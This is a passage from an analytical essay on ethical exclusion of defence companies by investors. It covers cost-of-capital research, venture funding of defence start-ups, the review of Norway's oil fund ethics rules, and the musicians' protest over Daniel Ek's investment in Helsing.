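| Share of investors' wealth that excludes defence | Extra cost of capital (basis points) | Extra cost per year on $1 billion of capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.12 | $12,000 |
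| 10% | 0.68 | $68,000 |
| 50% | 6.1 | $610,000 |
| 80% | 24 | $2.4 million |

These figures also assume that defence shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If the variance of their returns were twice the market's, the extra costs would double. Even then, if investors holding 80% of all wealth excluded the shares, the return investors require would rise by only half a percentage point, and the company would still build its drone factory.

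Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found in *The price of sin* a far larger effect for "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. From 1965 to 2006, American sin stocks returned roughly 2.5% to 3.5% a year more than comparable shares, and investors valued them 15% to 20% lower. Higher returns for shareholders mean that these companies pay more to raise capital. Pension funds, universities, banks and insurers held less of these companies than of similar ones, while mutual funds and independent advisers did not clearly avoid them. This pattern suggests that institutions under public scrutiny avoided the shares for moral reasons rather than because they were bad investments.

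The two findings about sin stocks are consistent, because a share is worth less when investors require a higher return. A standard formula values a share at next year's payout divided by the required return minus the payout's growth rate. If payouts grow by 4% a year, a share is worth 12.5 times next year's payout at a required return of 12%, but only 10 times, or 20% less, at 14%.

An effect of two or three percentage points is harder to reconcile with one of less than a basis point. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, the remaining investors buy whatever the excluders sell in return for a tiny discount. Hong and Kacperczyk think the discount has to be bigger, partly because professional managers charge fees of 1% to 1.5% and need neglected shares to be cheap enough to cover those fees. The remaining buyers may also be individuals who can bear less risk than a large pension fund. But part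 of the extra return may have compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits, especially against tobacco companies. American sin stocks other than tobacco still returned about 2.5% a year more, as did sin stocks in Canada and seven European countries, but the statistical evidence for both results is weaker.

None of this shows much about defence. Hong and Kacperczyk left defence companies out of their main analysis because they doubted many Americans considered defence sinful. Adding them gave similar results, but the brewers, casinos and cigarette makers still in the group could have produced those results by themselves. The effect on big American defence companies is probably small, because the Pentagon pays for much of their development work and fewer investors object to them than to tobacco companies. Companies that investors shun can also borrow. Sin companies had about 19% more debt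 relative to their market value than the typical company, perhaps because it is harder for the public to find out who lends to a company than who owns its shares.

### Whether exclusion can backfire

Even if exclusion makes capital more expensive, the company may not respond as the investor hopes. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that "brown" companies, the heaviest polluters, polluted more when financing became more expensive, while "green" companies barely changed their environmental impact when financing became cheaper.

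In a 2024 version of their paper, Hartzmark and Shue explain that cleaner production usually costs money now and pays off later. A company that has to pay more for capital, or fears bankruptcy, prefers quick returns, so it keeps running the dirty plant. They compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a maker of building materials that emitted 5.1 million. Eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would reduce carbon by less than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta. An investor who moves money from Martin Marietta to Travelers therefore rewards a company that has few emissions to cut.

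A weapons maker could face a similar choice. Suppose it can spend $50 million on a guidance system that would spare civilians and earn $100 million five years later. At a 10% cost of capital, that income is worth $62 million today, so the project goes ahead. At 20%, it is worth only $40 million, so the company may sell more of its existing, cruder missiles instead. It may also become less choosy about customers if it needs cash quickly.

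This extrapolates from Hartzmark and Shue's measurements of greenhouse gas emissions, and carefully made weapons do not always take longer to become profitable than carelessly made ones. Hartzmark and Shue also stress that other effects of exclusion may outweigh the one they found. Someone who wants fewer weapons of every kind might welcome expensive capital if it shrank the whole company, even if its remaining products were worse. And if Berk and van Binsbergen are right that exclusion barely changes the cost of capital, it can do little harm this way either.

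### Start-ups and their funders' contracts

If some investors avoid a large listed company, it can probably sell its shares to others at a slightly lower price, because it has thousands of possible shareholders. A start-up may have only a few possible funders. If it can approach 20 venture funds, each with an independent 10% chance of investing, it has an 88% chance of getting money from at least one. If contracts bar 12 of those funds from backing weapons, a weapons start-up's chance falls to 57%. In a small country with five suitable funds, three of them barred, its chance would fall from 41% to 19%.

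Berk and van Binsbergen agree that funding a company directly can do more than trading existing shares, but mainly when the investor funds something that others would consider unprofitable. They think refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because plenty of other investors will fund it. This is the inconsequence argument applied to finance, and it also depends on whether someone else would step in. The argument is therefore weaker for an unfamiliar weapon in a country with only five investment funds than for another company like Anduril.

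Funds have been loosening their contracts. Mathews (2024) reports in *Silicon Valley startups are invading the military market* that Steven Simoni, a co-founder of the anti-drone gun maker Allen Control Systems, saw many funds amend their bans while he was raising money. Other funds were interpreting the same terms more loosely. Founders raising money hear mostly from interested funds, so his impression may exaggerate the change. But amendments matter because a venture fund typically lasts about ten years, so a ban signed in 2019 would otherwise last until about 2029.

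The wording of a ban can affect which products get funded. In *Why more responsible investors are needed in defense VC investing*, published by ImpactAlpha, Susan Winterberg and Johannes Lenhard of VentureESG, which promotes responsible venture investing, describe interviews with more than 50 venture investors. Many limited partners, who supply venture funds' money, forbid investment in "weapons" or "arms and munitions", but most venture money in defence goes to other products, such as battlefield software, sensors and autonomous vehicles. A fund could therefore reject a start-up that makes rifles but accept one whose software chooses whom to shoot. If founders respond to these bans, they will shift from hardware towards software, which won't necessarily reduce the harm.

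Exclusions may also push founders towards dual-use products, but founders have other reasons to make them. Winterberg and Lenhard say that most defence start-ups look for civilian customers because armies are slow to buy. Some companies move in the opposite direction. Dedrone began by detecting drones over airports, stadiums and prisons, then turned to armed forces and signed 16 defence contracts in 2023. Its investors may have made the move easier, but demand for protection against drones would be enough to explain it.

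### The reversal in Europe

European lenders and funds used to be especially cautious about defence. Until 2024, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, financed dual-use projects only if they expected to earn more than half their revenue from civilian customers. A drone company that expected €6 million a year from armies and €4 million from farmers would have failed this test, which would have given it a reason to work harder on crop-spraying. The bank dropped the test, and in March 2025 it opened its lending to purely military projects such as barracks and surveillance drones, but still excluded weapons and ammunition.

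Other public and private investors also became more open to defence. The European Investment Fund, part of the same group and an investor in venture funds, launched a €175 million facility for dual-use defence technology in 2024. ImpactAlpha reported that by mid-2025 two large Danish pension funds, PFA and AkademikerPension, were considering whether to drop long-standing exclusions. The German venture firm Project A estimated that the number of European venture funds investing in defence had tripled in a year.

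Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection account for much of this change, but investors also had to explain it to savers who had chosen "sustainable" funds. They usually argue that sustainability depends on security, because war destroys homes, forests and power stations, and an occupied country cannot carry out its climate plans. Investors who care about those things, they say, should therefore be willing to pay to defend them.

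This is the argument from security again, and it has the same limits. It gives a fund a good reason to drop a blanket ban on defence, but it doesn't make every defence company a sustainable investment. A manager who uses it should be able to say which threat a product addresses and which governments can buy it. Critics quoted by Winterberg and Lenhard accuse some funds of hiding behind phrases such as "resilience investing". The accusation is fair when a fund sells itself to savers as ethical but mentions its investments in missiles only in an appendix. Savers who disagree about defence can choose different funds, but only if the funds describe themselves honestly.

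### Norway's oil fund

The most closely watched review is in Norway, whose state fund invests the country's oil wealth for future generations. The fund is worth about €1.8 trillion and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. For years it excluded makers of nuclear weapons on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. In 2025 critics attacked it for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and it sold those shares.

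In November 2025, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* announced a committee to review the ethical rules for Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norway had suspended the old rules that same week, partly because they could have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. A fund that owns shares across the world market can drop a few missile makers without much effect on its returns. The largest technology companies make up far more of that market, so excluding them is a much bigger financial risk. Such funds are therefore least likely to exclude the companies that sell general-purpose products to armies, however the armies use them.

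The committee reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises its main proposals:

- The fund could again invest in makers of nuclear weapons if they are based in a country that is allied with Norway and is a recognised nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- When the Council on Ethics finds a serious risk at a company, the central bank, which manages the fund, would normally try to influence the company before excluding it.
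- The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them.
- The fund would continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

The qualifying countries are the United States, Britain and France. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, adds that the committee would let financial considerations override ethical ones.

Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that the country relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its oil fund cannot invest in the companies that make them credible. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports furious replies, including from his own Labour Party. The leader of the party's youth organisation said the country could not rely on "earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity". Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing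 Progress Party, however, found it meaningless that the fund could not own companies from which Norway buys defence equipment.

Both sides can easily exaggerate how much the fund's decision would affect nuclear weapons. If Berk and van Binsbergen are even roughly right, buying existing shares would neither strengthen NATO's deterrent nor bring humanity closer to extinction. Governments decide how many warheads to order, and they have kept ordering them throughout Norway's exclusion.

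Stoltenberg has a point about Norway's own involvement in nuclear weapons. A country that asks its allies to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf is more involved in that threat than any shareholder, and selling shares does not change this. Limi has a similar point about conventional equipment, since a government that orders missiles contributes more to making them than someone who owns 1% of the manufacturer. But a person can accept something as a necessary evil without wanting to profit from it. Residents of a town that needs a prison may still object if the council buys shares in a company that earns more when more people go to jail. So the exclusion is compatible with NATO membership, but it does not show that Norwegians have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

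The proposal that the fund try to influence companies before excluding them has better support from the research, because an investor who sells its shares loses its vote. But the proposal needs a deadline, because a company has little reason to change if the fund can keep talking to it for ten years without results. The government has not yet decided and must first consult the public. Labour depends on the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and politicians from both parties have attacked the nuclear proposal.

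### Investors who promote defence

While some investors were loosening their exclusions, others were creating defence companies. Trae Stephens started Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale used a programme at his firm, 8VC, to co-found Epirus, which makes a microwave weapon for disabling swarms of drones. These investors probably had more effect on what got built than any pension fund that sold its shares in a missile maker.

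Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture investors' influence is harmful. Schwarz's argument in *Unicorns for Uniforms* starts with how venture funds make money. As many as 90% of start-ups fail, so the few successes have to be enormous. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and 18 of them return nothing. To triple the fund's $100 million, the other two must return $150 million each, or 30 times what the fund paid. A company that makes a modest profit selling a reliable radio to one army is useless to such a fund, even if the soldiers like the radio.

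The start-up also has to look bigger every 12 to 18 months, when it raises its next round of money, and ethical concerns don't fit a business that has to grow whatever the consequences. Armies normally take years to sign a contract, so investors, Schwarz argues, try to remake military purchasing to suit themselves. They hire former officials, lobby and sometimes sue, and they tell stories about a coming great-power war and about AI that will identify enemies precisely. In her view, the Pentagon has responded by buying faster with less oversight, and by favouring systems for surveillance and killing "at speed and scale".

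Schwarz's argument about incentives is convincing. A founder who tells investors that a targeting system needs three more years of testing may not get the money for it. It is harder to show how much investors have changed what armies want. The war in Ukraine made cheap drones look urgent even to generals who had no contact with venture capitalists, and Schwarz herself says that venture money is still small compared with the rest of the defence market. Slow purchasing can also do harm, if soldiers die while waiting for equipment to be approved.

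Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures, which backed Dedrone, had already told Mathews that with threats from China, Russia and North Korea, investors must work with their government and "can't be neutral on this". He may be right, but that doesn't answer Schwarz's complaint that investors who need rapid growth are a bad source of advice on what a threatened country should buy. A better answer is that venture investors lose their own money when a product fails, whereas taxpayers often pay for the failures of traditional contractors. That is an advantage as long as the army tests what it buys and can refuse it, but it disappears if lobbying gets the army to buy a product before anyone knows whether it works.

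Winterberg and Lenhard suggest a compromise in which responsible investors fund military technology but keep their usual practices. They propose clearer definitions in fund contracts and outside experts to monitor how customers use the products. An investor with a seat on a start-up's board could insist on such checks before putting in money, when the founders most need it. But a fund that asks difficult questions may lose the deal to one that doesn't, so limited partners would have to demand the same checks from many funds at once.

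### Daniel Ek, Helsing and the musicians

Daniel Ek, the co-founder of Spotify, is one of Europe's most prominent defence investors. In 2021 his investment company, Prima Materia, put €100 million into Helsing, a new German company that made AI software for armed forces, and Ek became its chairman. Helsing later began making attack drones, some for Ukraine. In June 2025 Prima Materia led a €600 million funding round for the company.

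Several bands, including Deerhoof, Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, responded by announcing they would take their music off Spotify, and Massive Attack followed in September. Spotify said it and Helsing were separate companies. Helsing said its technology was for deterrence in Europe and for Ukraine's defence.

Spotify is right that it and Helsing are separate companies, but the musicians were objecting to where its co-founder Daniel Ek's wealth went. Their songs add only a little to that wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a band brings in $100,000 a year for Spotify, which keeps $30,000 after royalties. If all of that $30,000 were profit and Ek owned 15% of the company, his share would be $4,500 a year, which might add $135,000 to the value of his stake. Losing a thousand such bands could cost him $135 million, but only if their listeners cancelled their subscriptions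 instead of playing something else. The protest was therefore unlikely to reduce the number of engineers at Helsing.

The bands had better reasons to leave than the effect on Helsing's budget. Musicians who have sung against war for decades may not want their work to enrich a weapons investor, even if leaving doesn't change what he does. They bear most of the loss themselves, in royalties and listeners. They may also influence others, since the founder of another consumer company might now hesitate to invest his fortune in drones. Whether that would be good depends on what the drones do. If they help Ukraine repel an invasion, the argument from security permits Helsing to make them and Ek to fund them, and a protest that deterred the next such investor would do harm.

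Ek's own money probably made the most difference at the start. In 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many European funds would not invest in weapons, and a new company had few other sources for €100 million. By 2025 European investors were competing to invest in defence, so Helsing could probably have raised most of the €600 million without him. If the musicians wanted to influence what Helsing built, they would have had a better chance in 2021, when hardly anyone had heard of it.

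As chairman, Ek is more responsible for Helsing's conduct than a pension fund with a few shares would be, and has more power to limit it. Helsing says it sells only to democracies. It loses little business by this rule while European governments are rearming and placing many orders. If those orders slow down and a rich autocracy offers to replace them, investors who paid for rapid growth will have a reason to want the rule relaxed, and Ek will have to decide whether to accept slower growth.
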